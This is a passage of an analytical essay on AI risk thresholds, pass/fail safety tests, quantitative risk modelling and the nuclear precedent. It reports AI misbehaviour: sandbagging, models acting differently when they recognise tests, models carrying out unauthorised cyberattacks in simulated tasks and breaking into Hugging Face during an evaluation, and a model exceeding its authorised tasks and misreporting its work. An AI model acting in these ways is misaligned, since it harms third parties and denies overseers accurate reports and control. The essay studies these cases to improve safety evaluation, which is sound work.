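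OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a developer can decide by capability thresholds. In August 2026, the company announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

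OpenAI tightened security without needing to know how many criminals would want to use Astra or what damage they would do. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the precautions included pausing one kind of training for two weeks and keeping the company's largest planned training run of another kind on hold. OpenAI was responding both to the threshold and to a recent incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

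The episode is weaker evidence that the threshold was in the right place. OpenAI's 2025 rule let development resume once the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. The company was also rewriting the framework by then. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, but neither that figure nor the length of a pause measures the remaining risk.

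In biology, it has been harder to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it said that several models had come close to its capability thresholds, but it could not establish whether they had crossed them. Its biological tests could neither rule out nor demonstrate a high risk, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian report on the change. This made the thresholds difficult to use as clear red lines. The Frontier Model Forum had acknowledged in 2025 that a single test is unlikely to settle the question in biology, and that nobody yet knew which combination of evidence would.

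OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it can measure the relevant capability. In 2025 it put several other dangers on a separate research list, including "sandbagging", where a model performs worse on tests than it would in real use. A sandbagging model could score below every capability threshold while being capable enough to exceed them. OpenAI planned to find tests that overcome the problem, or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real capabilities.

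When tests are inconclusive, a cautious company can treat the threshold as crossed, as OpenAI did at first with Astra. But tests can almost never rule out an ability completely, so the company still needs a limit on the likelihood that the model has it. A 30% chance is clearly too high, but the company has to decide whether 1% is low enough. This likelihood is easier to estimate than the likelihood of an attack, because the company can run more tests on the model.

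## Pass/fail tests used in place of a risk level

A pass/fail test is a technical test with a preset score that determines whether a model may proceed. A developer could require, for example, that a model refuse at least 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests.

Developers have practical reasons to like such tests. They can run a test before release, when there is no record of harm to study, and repeat it on every new version of the model. Someone else with the same questions can check the result, whereas no quick experiment would settle a disagreement about the yearly chance of a biological attack. A required score also leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "meaningful uplift".

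Somebody still has to choose the passing score, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that capability tests can contain an unstated risk tolerance. A developer that requires 95% refusals instead of 99.9% accepts up to 50 times as many dangerous answers, however much harm it believes they would do. Anthropic was reluctant to set such scores in its 2025 policy. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and wanted the flexibility to argue the case for each model instead of using tests its board had approved beforehand.

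### Ruling out a danger, screening for it and testing safeguards

Tests meant to rule out a danger work best when the task is easier than the dangerous one. If a model can't find a deliberate mistake in a written laboratory procedure, it probably can't guide a novice through the procedure at a bench. A model that finds the mistake may still be a poor guide, so a low score on an easy test is more informative than a high one.

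A rule-out result applies only to the models that the developer tested. In 2025, xAI relied on such a result for cyberattacks. Outside testers had given its models realistic tasks that required finding and combining many security flaws, and the models did worse than a human professional. xAI concluded that training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests was enough for the time being. By June 2026, xAI said that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with planning attacks and exploiting flaws, and it had added filters and monitoring.

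A screening test shows whether a model needs closer study. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes two stages of testing. Automated tests come first because OpenAI can run them often. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. The next stage is a "deep dive", which could involve experts trying to misuse the model or a study in a real laboratory. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and decides whether the model has reached the capability threshold.

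A false alarm at the screening stage leads only to some extra testing, so OpenAI can set its indicative thresholds low. It is more serious if the automated tests miss a dangerous model, since that model may never get a deep dive. Outsiders can't judge how cautious the thresholds are, because the framework doesn't list the scores. The Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping from OpenAI's capability thresholds to particular tests or scores.

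Safeguard tests measure whether protections work, for example how often a model refuses or how often a monitor catches a harmful action. OpenAI's framework includes several possible tests. In one, testers train a model to misbehave and check that monitors detect it with "a high recall rate", meaning that they miss few cases, but OpenAI doesn't specify how high the rate must be.

The purpose of the test determines which version of the model to use. A model that refuses dangerous questions can fail a biology exam that it has the knowledge to pass, so a developer trying to rule out an ability should first remove the refusals. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for this approach, one of the highest scores in their study. For a safeguard test,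 the developer should use the product exactly as customers will get it.

### xAI's limits on dangerous answers and dishonesty

xAI published the clearest pass marks. In August 2025, the company set two "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK.

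xAI developed the biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and included harmless questions as well as restricted ones. The harmless ones are useful because a model that refused everything would easily meet the limit. But xAI didn't limit how many harmless questions a model could refuse, and because the set is internal, outsiders can't rerun the test.

xAI has published more about how it measures refusals in general. For the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it collected requests that showed clear criminal intent and translated them into several languages, producing thousands in all. Another AI model graded whether Grok had refused. xAI then repeated the test with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This method is cheap and easy to repeat, but the results also depend on the grading model's accuracy.

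MASK measures honesty by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when pressured to lie. xAI used MASK as its test for loss of control, and a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. This seems mostly right, because lying under pressure from a user is different from hiding aims of its own, and a model with hidden aims could answer MASK honestly. Honesty still matters for control, since people who supervise a model often rely on its account of what it did, but that hardly justifies a pass mark of 50%.

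Shortly after publishing the framework, xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the release violated the framework's dishonesty limit. xAI said it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the MASK results didn't "currently pose serious concerns". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit had no exception for programming models. The post adds that xAI didn't report whether it had met its limit on restricted questions, and that meeting either limit would be little evidence of safety.

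Outsiders could detect the breach because the limit was a number and xAI had published the result. If the framework had required only "acceptable honesty", xAI could have claimed the model complied.

Both limits were still in the version of xAI's framework dated 30 December 2025, which also repeated xAI's plan to add limits for other tests. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither limit and no new ones. xAI had dropped specific thresholds once before. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of the 2025 framework contained capability thresholds that the final version omitted. They also note that Grok 4, released between the draft and the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

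xAI has continued to measure refusals. It reports in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even when attackers use jailbreaks. That may be a better result than the old limit required, but the current framework doesn't commit xAI to matching it with the next model.

### Why two reviewers disagreed about xAI's limits

SaferAI's study found that none of the 12 companies had specified a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits xAI with "quantitative thresholds". Both organisations assessed xAI's August 2025 framework, so a change of version doesn't explain the difference.

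SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute classified xAI's two limits differently. SaferAI distinguishes signs of danger from measures of how well safeguards work. It counted both limits as signs of danger, with "no deployment" as the response, so it gave xAI 10% for numerical danger thresholds and 0% for numerical safeguard thresholds. The Future of Life Institute described the limits as quantitative without making this distinction.

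The 0% looks harsh, because one of SaferAI's own examples of a proper safeguard threshold is a refusal rate above 99%, and answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions means refusing more than 95%. But SaferAI reasonably complains that xAI seemed to use one score both for how dangerous the model was and for how much risk remained after safeguards. Answering only 4% of restricted questions shows that a safeguard works if the model was trained to refuse them or a filter blocks its answers, but a model could also score 4% because it doesn't know much biology.

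More importantly, both reviewers found that xAI hadn't justified its limits. SaferAI found no reasoning that connected them to a risk model, and the Future of Life Institute found that xAI hadn't tied them to any threat scenario or particular safeguard. xAI didn't explain in the framework why it set the limit at 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. By July 2026, several companies had revised their frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute was complaining that some of the new versions lacked quantitative thresholds.

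### Anthropic's biology trial for Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic instead derived pass marks from a risk model. The system card for Claude Opus 4 describes the test, an uplift trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, and another could also use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. Graders scored the plans, and Anthropic compared the groups' average scores.

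Anthropic used a risk model to set two thresholds for how much an AI model's help improved scores. The risk would be acceptable if scores improved by no more than 2.8 times, and the additional risk would be significant if they improved by 5 times or more. Results in between would be unclear.

The group without the model scored about 25% on average, and the group with it scored about 63%, or about 2.5 times as high. That ratio was below the lower mark, but Anthropic thought it was close enough that it couldn't rule out that the model needed stronger protection. As a precaution, it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards of its AI safety level 3.

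That caution is reasonable because a few weak or strong participants could shift the average in a small trial by a few percentage points. If the comparison group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same result for Claude would have been an improvement of 2.9 times, above the lower mark. The upper mark of 5 times was impossible to reach with a comparison group at 25%, since even a perfect score of 100% would have been an improvement of only 4 times.

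Like any limit on uplift, the marks also depend on how many attackers there are, which the trial didn't test. If an attacker's chance of success rose in proportion to the scores, and there were twice as many attackers as Anthropic assumed, the lower mark would have to fall from 2.8 to 1.9 to keep the added risk the same, and Claude Opus 4 would have failed. But a plan that scores 2.5 times as high probably isn't exactly 2.5 times as likely to work. The system card doesn't include the calculation behind the marks, so readers can't tell how Anthropic dealt with this.

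Even so, these pass marks are more useful than xAI's, because someone who thinks 2.8 is too lenient can question what Anthropic assumed about attackers. xAI states no assumptions behind its limit of 1 in 20.

### What a pass proves

If a developer sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses all of them, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. When a test produces no failures, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

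An attacker can try more than once, so even a low failure rate may not offer much protection. The last column below shows the number of independent tries an attacker would need for a 50% chance of getting at least one answer if the true failure rate were at the upper bound.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence | Tries for an even chance of one answer |
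|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 7 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 70 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 700 |
| 3 million | About 1 in a million | About 700,000 |

xAI's limit allowed an answer rate of almost 5%. At 5%, the chance of at least one answer in 14 independent tries is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%.

In practice, repeated attempts are often not independent. A 5% answer rate might mean that the model answers each question one time in 20, so an attacker can get an answer by asking repeatedly. It might also mean that the model always answers one question in 20 and never answers the rest, so an attacker gets the answer on the first try or not at all. The average can also conceal a high answer rate on one topic. If a test has 40 questions on each of five topics and the model answers nine, all on the same topic, it passes with an overall rate of 4.5% despite answering more than a fifth of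 the questions on that topic.

A model can also pass by luck. With 200 questions, a limit of "fewer than 1 in 20" allows up to nine answers. A model whose true rate is 6%, above the limit, has about a 23% chance of giving nine or fewer. If the developer tests five slightly different versions, each with a true rate of 6% and each on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 74%. Being able to repeat a test is therefore an advantage only if the developer doesn't keep testing until a model passes. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the developer would have to allow at most four answers in 200. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests building this kind of safety margin into thresholds.

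The probability of harm depends on more than a model's test score. If 10 people each make 14 independent tries at a 5% answer rate, about five of them will get at least one answer. If 1,000 people do the same, about 510 will, though the model and its score haven't changed. The harm also depends on what the answer contains and whether the person has the skill and materials to use it. Researchers have methods for turning test scores into probabilities of harm, but those methods need evidence from outside the test.

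### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

A test stops being useful for ruling out danger once most new models get nearly full marks. Cybench, one of the tests on xAI's 2025 list, has 40 tasks. Two models that solve all 40 get the same score even if only one of them could break into a well-defended company. When scores are that high, the developer has to find harder tasks or treat the danger as present.

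Harder tests take time to write, and developers have to choose whether to publish them. Anyone can check results on a public test, but the questions may end up in later models' training data, and those models can then score well from memory. A private test avoids this problem but requires outsiders to trust the developer. It would help with both problems if independent testers ran private tests, but companies rarely promise this for safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check that their protections against misuse were sufficient, and both companies left it optional.

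A more basic difficulty is that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. xAI acknowledged in 2025 that a system might do this intentionally or unintentionally. Running more trials doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the requests in a safeguard test as artificial and always refuses those. Only about 30 of 300 refusals are then evidence about real use, so the upper bound on the failure rate in real use is about 10% instead of 1%.

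Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, it attacked after testers had explicitly told it that anything not listed was off limits. The institute cautioned that OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off and that the model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced its behaviour. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it wouldn't do elsewhere. The institute still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, which seems right, since a model could also mistake a real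 system for a simulation.

GPT-5.5 carried out no such attacks, but the institute ran a smaller set of tests on it. If that set had 30 runs, zero attacks would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, which is higher than the rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model that behaves the same in tests and in real use will still meet situations that the tests didn't include. xAI's jailbreak test for Grok 4.20 used single-message attack templates, but a real attacker can spread a request over a long conversation. Under the 2025 framework, xAI could also let vetted customers get answers that its models would refuse to give other people, so its limit on restricted answers was a poor measure of what those customers could get. New tools can also make an old model more capable, so some companies commit to retesting at set intervals. Naver's interval is three months, or sooner if performance increases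 sixfold. Most of the companies in SaferAI's study set no regular schedule.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex that October, because of internal test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

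OpenAI gave no estimate of how likely the model was to cause harm, or how much harm it might cause. It didn't need one to see that the model had got worse at following limits. Advocates of pass/fail tests claim that a test result alone can stop a commercially important release, and the decision is good evidence for that claim.

It is weaker evidence for fixing the score in advance. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but the report didn't identify them. OpenAI hasn't published the scores or the "bar", so outsiders can't tell whether it set a pass mark beforehand or judged the results too poor after seeing them. It might also have released a model with the same scores if it hadn't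 had two recent incidents. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and it had just paused some of its training after another incident.

If the bar was simply the previous model's performance, it has the weakness of any moving baseline, which is that a model can pass by matching a poor predecessor. GPT-6 Astra, which set the standard for its successor, had carried out unauthorised attacks in more than a quarter of the institute's simulated runs.

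OpenAI also has a reason not to make the bar as strict as possible. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, and that Jain finds it difficult to balance this persistence against staying within permitted limits. A model that asked for permission at every step would do well on a test of scope, but few people would want to use it. Tests can measure both usefulness and unauthorised actions, but OpenAI still has to decide how many unauthorised actions to accept in exchange for a more useful model. The company plans to investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

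## Whether likelihood can be estimated for systems without an accident record

A risk threshold is of little use unless someone can estimate risk well enough to compare with it. SaferAI's researchers think specialists can estimate AI risk at least roughly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes how, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. Sceptics reply that nobody can calculate the odds of something that has never happened, and that a precise figure makes a guess look like a measurement.

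### Why AI risk is hard to estimate

AI researchers have far fewer past failures to count than nuclear engineers do. Even the records of ordinary cyberattacks are incomplete, because criminals don't publish their failed attempts and victims can report only the attacks they notice. If an event has never happened, researchers can set only a loose upper limit on its likelihood. By the statistical rule for tests with no failures, 30 years without a certain kind of biological attack would show only that its yearly chance was probably below about 10%.

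Attackers also change their methods. The Cl0p gang used to steal its victims' data and encrypt their files, then make them pay to get the files back. Increasingly, it only steals the data and threatens to publish it. An estimate of how often gangs manage to encrypt files does not help predict what a gang like this will do next.

Researchers can't list every route to harm, and any route they miss makes the estimated risk too low. SaferAI's method doesn't cover entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack, which its researchers expect to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That expectation may be reasonable for common cybercrime, but it is harder to accept for catastrophes, most of which would be new.

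Models also improve quickly. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks that Anthropic ran. Building a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the specific danger, so the best available AI may have changed by the time they finish.

### SaferAI's six steps

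The method is easiest to follow through one of its scenarios, in which gangs of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware.

The researchers begin by choosing scenarios. They combine types of attacker, target and attack, which in cybersecurity gives about 560 possibilities. They then keep a few that are realistic, have mostly happened before, and seem like attacks AI would help with.

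Next, they break each scenario into quantities that a specialist can estimate:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack. In the ransomware scenario, a gang has to break in (60%), run its malicious code (50%), gain administrator rights (70%) and complete six further steps. Each percentage assumes that the gang has completed the earlier steps, and multiplying all nine gives about 6.4%. This method uses more factors than Wisakanto and colleagues' three-factor formula, and it shows defenders which step is most likely to stop an attack.

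The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the damage attackers would cause without useful AI. The low and high values for gangs and attempts in the table are the researchers' own 5th and 95th percentiles. The other values are products or sums of all the low values, or of all the high ones.

| Quantity | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
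| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |
| Damage per success | $0.35 million | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Yearly damage | $29,000 | $102 million | $16 billion |

The best estimates give 128 successful attacks a year. The range in the bottom row is far too wide to be useful, but the quantities are very unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest values at once.

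Many of the inputs are judgement calls. To count the gangs, the researchers needed to know how many use "double extortion", which means stealing data as well as encrypting it. One source found a second form of extortion in 41% of attacks, while others found stolen data in 83% to 96% of cases. The researchers used 40%. Using 83% would have doubled their estimates of both the number of gangs and the total damage. Three calculations of attempts per gang gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers settled on 200.

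They also compared the result with reported ransom payments. By their estimates, each gang collects about $2.1 million a year. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as members of these gangs, victims worldwide would pay $600 million a year, which is not far from the $813 million that the analytics company Chainalysis reported for 2024. This suggests that the estimates of attempts, success rate and ransom size are about right in combination, though one could be too high and another too low.

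Fourth, the researchers measure what an AI system can do with two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which is a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They match each quantity in the formula to the test that seems more relevant to it. Some of the matches are poor. They linked ransom size to Cybench because it includes encryption puzzles, but they admit that ransom size may have little to do with either test.

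Fifth, specialists estimate how AI would change each quantity, assuming that a particular test task is the hardest one the AI can reliably solve. Each person gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The group discusses its answers with the help of experienced forecasters, and then everyone revises their estimates privately. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities from specialists.

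Small increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in damage. Suppose a specialist expects an AI to raise the number of gangs from 10 to 12, each gang's yearly attempts from 200 to 240, and the chance of success from 6.4% to 8%, with no change in the damage per success. None of these factors rises by more than 25%, but the yearly damage rises by 80%, to about $184 million.

The last step is a simulation. A computer picks one specialist, draws a value for each quantity from that person's ranges, and calculates the yearly damage. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a probability distribution, which anyone could compare with a limit such as "at most a 5% chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion".

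### What the cyber study found

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models. They compared each model's baseline with a scenario in which attackers had full use of the best AI of October 2025, and with another in which AI could solve essentially all the tasks in both tests.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated damage with the best AI of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur criminal | Redirecting invoice payments through fake emails | Up, by the largest factor |
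| One to three criminals | Stealing data with bought passwords, for extortion | Up |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Up |
| Gang of about ten | Flooding a bank's or company's systems with traffic | Up |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against small and medium-sized companies | Up |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against large companies | Down |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotaging a regional electricity supplier | Up |
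| Leading cyber institution | Sabotaging a large electricity supplier | Up |
| Top unit of a leading state | Stealing weapons designs | Down |

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they told to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

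For the scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the experts'. Its estimates of the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so the experts expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. A company applying a risk threshold to this scenario could therefore pass or fail depending on whether it used estimates from people or from a language model.

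The ranges were also very wide. The table gives the language model's results for the same ransomware scenario.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely yearly damage | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves both sets of tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With the AI of 2025, the high end of the range is about 200 times the low end. The most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but comparing the two doesn't show whether AI made a difference, because the baseline came from multiplying best guesses and the values in the table came from simulations.

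The method probably accounts for part of the apparent fall in damage in two scenarios. The language model's explanations sometimes included AI tools misleading skilled attackers or slowing them down, which is possible. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which by itself lowers the average. The researchers calculate the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. If the range narrows to between 8 and 12 and the most likely number is still 10, the average falls to 10.

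The language model also sometimes predicted less damage from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though such an AI could by assumption solve the easier ones too. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking it into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

The researchers also assumed that attackers could get around every safeguard and that defenders would not improve, which overestimates the damage. Leaving out new kinds of attack and not separately modeling rare, extremely costly attacks underestimates it. Nor did they model how a change in one quantity would affect another. For example, if AI doubled an attack's chance of success and this attracted twice as many gangs, the damage would quadruple.

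Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Their results on what contributes to the risk are more useful. None of the four quantities accounts for most of the increase across all nine scenarios, so a developer that tested only whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss much of the added damage.

### From one test score to one quantity, and from laboratory skill to an epidemic

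The cyber study grew out of a smaller one, *Mapping AI benchmark data to quantitative risk estimates through expert elicitation* (2025), in which SaferAI researchers linked one indicator, based on Cybench, to one quantity in a risk model. This is easier for experts, but it doesn't give a figure for harm, because the other quantities in the model could also change.

A Cybench score is also an uncertain guide to real attacks because the tasks are competition puzzles. When Murray and colleagues compared the reasons behind the estimates, they found that the language model considered an AI that could solve every task less useful to attackers than people did. Neither the model nor the people could cite data on how much such an AI helps real criminals. More estimates of the same kind would show more clearly how much people disagree, but they wouldn't show who is right.

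Luca Righetti and John Halstead have made similar estimates for biology. They start from a hypothetical result, such as an AI enabling an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. They then estimate how much this would raise the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic.

Here too, the result depends on how many people would try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million people have the relevant education. If the share of them capable of an attack rises by 10 percentage points, 5 million more people become capable. If 1 in 50 million capable people attempts an attack each year, and 5% of attempts cause an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises by about 1 in 200. If only 1 in 5 billion attempts one, it rises by about 1 in 20,000. A careful laboratory study could measure the 10-point rise fairly well, but it could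 not measure how many capable people would attempt an attack, which accounts for the hundredfold difference between the two results.

Even so, a government that knows more about would-be attackers can replace the assumption about intent and keep the rest of the estimate.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when American power plants had not run long enough to have an accident record. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually known as WASH-1400, was the first full attempt to use the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to calculate the risk. The team, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

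In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the study's method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted.

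The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island improved the reputation of the Reactor Safety Study in one respect. The accident began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open, and operators made it worse by misreading what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. It had identified a neglected danger, even though nobody could rely on its estimate of the total risk.

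The accident record is a weak test of the total. The world's nuclear power plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 per reactor implies about one melted core. Major accidents have melted five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is five times the expected number, or three times if Fukushima counts once. But Rasmussen's team studied two American plants, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design.

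American plants alone have had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. If the yearly chance were 1 in 20,000, the probability of at least one accident in that time would be 22%, so the record doesn't contradict the estimate. Later studies of individual American plants mostly gave figures between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. Over the same 5,000 reactor-years, the probability of at least one accident would be 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one. Half a century of operation is weak evidence against the lowest estimates and barely helps to choose among the rest.

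SaferAI's researchers cite nuclear power as an industry that moved from verbal to numerical assessment over decades. The comparison supports their case for tracing how accidents happen. But nuclear analysts could use the failure rates of parts such as pumps, which engineers can measure and which stay much the same from year to year. The nearest equivalent for AI is a test score, and experts have to guess how test scores relate to harm.

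### What evidence can check an estimate

Past forecasts about AI give little reason for confidence in experts. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022, people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

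SaferAI's method avoids part of this problem by asking experts how much an AI with a given ability would change the risk, without asking them to predict when it will exist. An expert's record at predicting AI progress is therefore weak evidence of how accurate these estimates are, and nobody has yet scored experts on the estimates themselves.

Murray and colleagues tested one expert who reviewed their baseline figures. They secretly replaced three of the 12 probabilities, and the reasoning behind them, with false ones. He objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that an expert can catch a badly wrong figure, though it comes from a single reviewer. It does not test estimates about future AI, for which no correct answer was available.

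Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The precedent is a good one because terrorists, like hackers, adapt to defences. Insurers know what they cover and what it would cost to replace, so their estimates of damage should be better than a developer's.

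However, insurers can estimate the loss from a described attack without knowing how likely it is. If they agree that an AI-enabled attack on a port would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year if the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, but $100,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. Carpenter's proposal would therefore help most with the severity part of a risk threshold.

Actual incidents would be the best evidence, and by 2026 there were more to count. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of runs. With so few runs, the true rate under those test conditions could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Dividing 19 by 122, which gives 16%, would overstate how many runs went wrong, because several actions happened in the same run.

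Researchers can't apply the 8% rate to ordinary use, because testers choose situations in which a model might misbehave and may switch off safeguards or give it tools that customers don't have. Suppose that comparable situations arise in 1 in 100,000 ordinary sessions, and that the model behaves the same way in them. It would then take an unsanctioned action in 1 in 1.25 million sessions, or about eight times a day if people start 10 million sessions daily. To estimate harm, a researcher would also need to know how many of those actions hurt anyone.

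An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that commentators have extrapolated too far from such cases, because every high-profile incident involved models in training or in tests designed to find their limits. Its writers have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of catastrophe and claim no expertise in AI.

This warning about rates is fair, but developers also test constantly, and testing can itself cause harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, they attacked a real company. Developers could properly estimate the risk from evaluations by counting such break-ins per thousand evaluations. To estimate the risk from released products, they would have to count incidents among customers and publish how much people use the models.

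### The case against precise figures

Sceptics object mainly to "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* notes that AI researchers' estimates range from 0% to 99%. If cardiologists who had seen the same scans disagreed that much about a patient, nobody would treat their figures as measurements of the patient's heart. The essay accepts probabilities in other fields but denies that a 15% chance of extinction is a claim about the world.

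AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* attributes disagreement over likelihood estimates to the lack of similar past events, which forecasters usually start from. It argues that the Industrial Revolution and past accidents with mass deaths are no guide to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. Without comparable events, it argues, estimates lack the justification a government needs to impose costs on people. The forum post *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* adds that more intelligence or computing power would not help, because the data needed to choose between estimates don't exist.

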